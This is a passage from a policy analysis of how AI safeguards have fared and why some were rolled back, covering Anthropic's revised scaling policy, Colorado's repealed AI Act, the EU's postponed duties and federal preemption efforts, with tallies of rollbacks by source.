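Many AI safeguards are too new for this rate to mean much. Twelve laws in force for three months each would total only three years. Even if their true rollback rate were 0.125 a year, the chance of seeing no rollbacks would be about 69 percent. Weak laws also last partly because they require so little. South Korea's maximum fine of about $20,000, for example, gives companies little reason to lobby for repeal. The rate also cannot be calculated for a law that legislators repeal before it takes effect, because that law has spent no time in force.

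### Anthropic's promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund compare it with the earlier versions.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing if protections aren't ready | Implied promise | Dropped |
| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons | In place | Kept, whatever competitors do |
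| Security against theft by governments | Promised for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Public assessment of overall risk | Not required | Every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |
| Future safety work | Broad standards for later levels | A roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |

Anthropic gave two main reasons for dropping the promise. It argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also wanted to end the pressure, which Karnofsky had described, to deny that its models had reached a threshold.

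The first reason isn't entirely convincing, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. The original policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing toward catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic could have kept the promise and used the exception when it needed to.

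Williams and Freund think this would have been worse, since it would have tempted Anthropic to argue that each new model added little risk. They prefer an openly weaker policy to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. They also point out that if the problem is competition, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation, and that it could have made promises that were easier to keep and didn't depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of safety staff.

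Other, harsher critics argued that a promise isn't a commitment if the company can rewrite it when it becomes hard to keep, and that some people had made career decisions based on that promise. The new reports give outsiders more information than before, but they are a poor substitute for a pause because Anthropic can report that a model's risk is unacceptable and still release it.

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and added a clause that let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its protections were recommendations for the whole industry, and that its own use of them might depend on what others did. Its record is more mixed because it has also added risks to its framework, including manipulation.

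### What outlived Biden's order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He could do so alone because Congress had never voted on the order.

The White House commitments, the testing agreements, the testing institute and NIST's guidance on generative AI all survived because none of them depended on the order. California legislators later put the order's compute threshold into SB 53.

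The duty to report hasn't returned at the federal level. The closest replacement is the early access scheme in Trump's June 2026 order, which is voluntary and covers only hacking.

Seven of the safeguards coded earlier came from US presidents and federal departments. They were in force for a combined total of about 13 years, counting each only until its first rollback. Three were rolled back: the reporting duty, the January 2025 controls on model weights, and the Biden purchasing rules, whose deadline the Trump administration extended by a year. This is about 0.22 rollbacks per year in force. However, all three rollbacks came within four months of Trump's inauguration, so an executive safeguard may be fairly safe for most of a presidency and then very vulnerable when the other party takes over.

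### Colorado's AI Act

In 2024 Colorado became the first state with a broad AI law. It required companies to take reasonable care to keep "high-risk" systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, from discriminating. It also required them to manage risks and assess each system's impact. Governor Jared Polis signed it but said legislators should make it less burdensome. In 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026.

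xAI sued to block the law on April 9, 2026. It argued that the law violated free speech and forced developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows that the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. Three days later, with the state's agreement, the court barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the law, or any replacement, until after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction.

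Legislators introduced a replacement on May 1 and passed it 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on May 14, before the original act had ever taken effect.

The lawsuit probably sped up the repeal, but opposition to the act began much earlier. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) describes two years of delays and failed amendments, and the governor had wanted changes from the start.

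Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty of care, the risk management and the impact assessments. What remains works in stages:

1. The developer tells its business customers what the system is for, what its known limits are and what kinds of data it learned from.
2. A company that uses the system tells people beforehand that it will influence a decision about something like a job, a loan or medical care.
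3. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the system's part in it.
4. That person can ask for corrections to inaccurate data and for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

These rights could help someone whom a hiring program wrongly rejects. But a company no longer has to check whether its program rejects too many people of a particular race or age. An applicant can't discover such a pattern from one explanation. Ordinary discrimination law still applies.

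Only the attorney general can enforce the new law. Until 2030, a company will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the state can take it to court.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but enforcement may start much later. Under the court's order, the attorney general can't act on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the judge rules on an injunction. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado finalizes its rules to request one, and the docket showed no request by mid-November. Once enforcement starts, the attorney general plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Crenshaw wanted a binding grace period instead, since the attorney general could abandon an informal policy at any time.

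### The EU's postponement

The EU postponed similar duties but did not repeal them. Under the AI Act, companies that make or use high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. The duties for those uses now start on December 2, 2027. Those for AI built into products such as medical devices start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

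Unfinished standards are a reasonable excuse for a delay, but a delay also gives companies more time to lobby for weaker duties. The AI Act's high-risk duties, like Colorado's, would affect employers, banks and hospitals that had never thought of themselves as AI companies, so more businesses had a reason to object. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which started on schedule, apply to far fewer companies, many of which already had safety frameworks.

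### Federal attempts to override state laws

Preemption could roll back many state laws at once, and Congress and the Trump administration have tried several ways to impose it. The entries from December 11 onward draw on Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) and, for the June draft, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

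| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The House passes a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | The Senate removes it in July by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Republican leaders try to add preemption to the annual defense bill | Congress leaves it out |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump orders a task force to sue states and makes those with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money | No ruling against a state law by late November 2026 |
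| March 20, 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No statute |
| June 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, draft a bill with three years of preemption | Replaced by a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act |
| July 1, 2026 | The FTC proposes a statement that laws like Colorado's original act can conflict with federal rules | Still a proposal in late November |

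The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group firmly opposed to preemption, argues that neither a president nor the FTC can override state laws. Its basic point about the president is sound. Federal law overrides state law under the Constitution, but an executive order can't create such law without authority from Congress. The FTC has a stronger argument because it relies on a statute that Congress passed, though that statute doesn't mention AI.

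In Colorado, the Justice Department argued that the state's effort to prevent discrimination was itself discriminatory, and didn't rely on preemption. The discrimination argument would be very hard to use against SB 53, which doesn't deal with discrimination.

xAI has so far failed to block laws in two other states. Minnesota's law against AI tools that create fake nudes took effect in August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. A judge refused to suspend it in September, so the state can enforce it while the case proceeds, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes the ruling mainly to xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm, so the ruling is weak evidence of whether the law is constitutional. xAI has appealed. It also appealed a ruling that left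 in place a California law requiring developers to disclose what they trained their models on, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Of the three states, only Colorado agreed to delay enforcement, and its governor had wanted a different law.

Trump's order hasn't stopped states from passing new laws either. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found states increasingly active six months after the order.

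The FRONTIER Act is the most serious remaining threat to state laws on frontier AI, but it could also strengthen the rules. According to a statement from its sponsors on Capitol Releases, it would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to outside audits and report critical incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. SB 53 doesn't require audits. The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in those three areas. That would block much of what Governor Newsom's administration proposed in November, including mandatory outside testing. States could still pass laws to protect minors and regulate companies that use AI.

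On November 19, Trahan proposed going further by letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. The federal law would then set a minimum, although someone would still have to decide which state laws were more protective. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the proposal's chances. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law that broadly preempts state AI rules.

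### Survival by source

The table takes the 55 safeguards coded earlier and groups them by who adopted them. It adds four that were rolled back: Anthropic's promise to pause, OpenAI's tracking of persuasion, Colorado's original act and the EU's high-risk duties. Some of the rollbacks were partial. The "other" column covers measures that ended as planned, haven't started or have an unknown status.

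| Adopted by | Total | In force | Rolled back | Other | What was rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and other private bodies | 25 | 16 | 4 | 5 | Anthropic's pause promise, OpenAI's persuasion tracking, Gemini's default filters, IBM's withdrawal from facial recognition |
| Companies, as promises to governments | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Legislatures and city governments | 15 | 9 | 3 | 3 | Colorado's act, EU high-risk duties, New Orleans's facial recognition ban |
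| Presidents, ministries and agencies | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 | Biden's reporting duty, model-weight controls, US purchasing rules |
| Regulators and courts, against one company | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 | FTC settlement with Rytr |
| Total | 59 | 37 | 11 | 11 | |

The table shows no rollbacks of promises to governments, mainly because nobody enforces these promises and a company can ignore one without formally withdrawing. The company row probably omits some rollbacks too, since a developer can weaken an internal control without telling anyone, whereas a legislature has to vote in public to weaken a law.

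### What protected the survivors

Legal force alone did little to protect safeguards. Seven of the 28 enforceable duties were at least partly rolled back, compared with four of the other 31 measures. Some of that gap arises because legal changes are easier to see, and two of the seven were included in the count because they had been rolled back. But binding duties also give companies more reason to lobby and sue. Laws did take longer to undo, since opponents of Colorado's law needed two years, while Trump could cancel Biden's order in a day.

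An outside enforcer helps a safeguard last if no single official can decide to stop enforcing it. The FTC canceled its settlement with Rytr after control of the commission changed, and Colorado's attorney general agreed to halt enforcement of the state's entire AI law. California's chatbot law, SB 243, is harder to suspend this way because injured users can sue under it.

Measures that place little burden on developers tend to last. Developers have published model cards since 2019, and nobody has campaigned against them. OpenAI's default of not training on business customers' data has survived because those customers want it. However, a safeguard may be a light burden because it does very little.

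Expensive measures seem more likely to last when the infrastructure for them already exists. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic kept the filters and security it had already built, but made stronger security, which it hadn't built, only a recommendation. It had already paid much of the cost of ASL-3 and had staff to run it, and removing the protections would have been a visible step backward. The American testing center similarly had staff, methods and agreements that a new administration could use for its own purposes.

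Safeguards are also harder to remove when several governments require them. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, for example, but still has to assess manipulation under the EU's Code of Practice. Companies that make automated decisions may be in a similar position in January, when California's and Colorado's rules take effect on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's rules cover fewer systems than Colorado's because they exclude those with meaningful human involvement. They still generally let people opt out or appeal to a human. A company that builds an appeals process for California would save little if Colorado repealed its right to human review.
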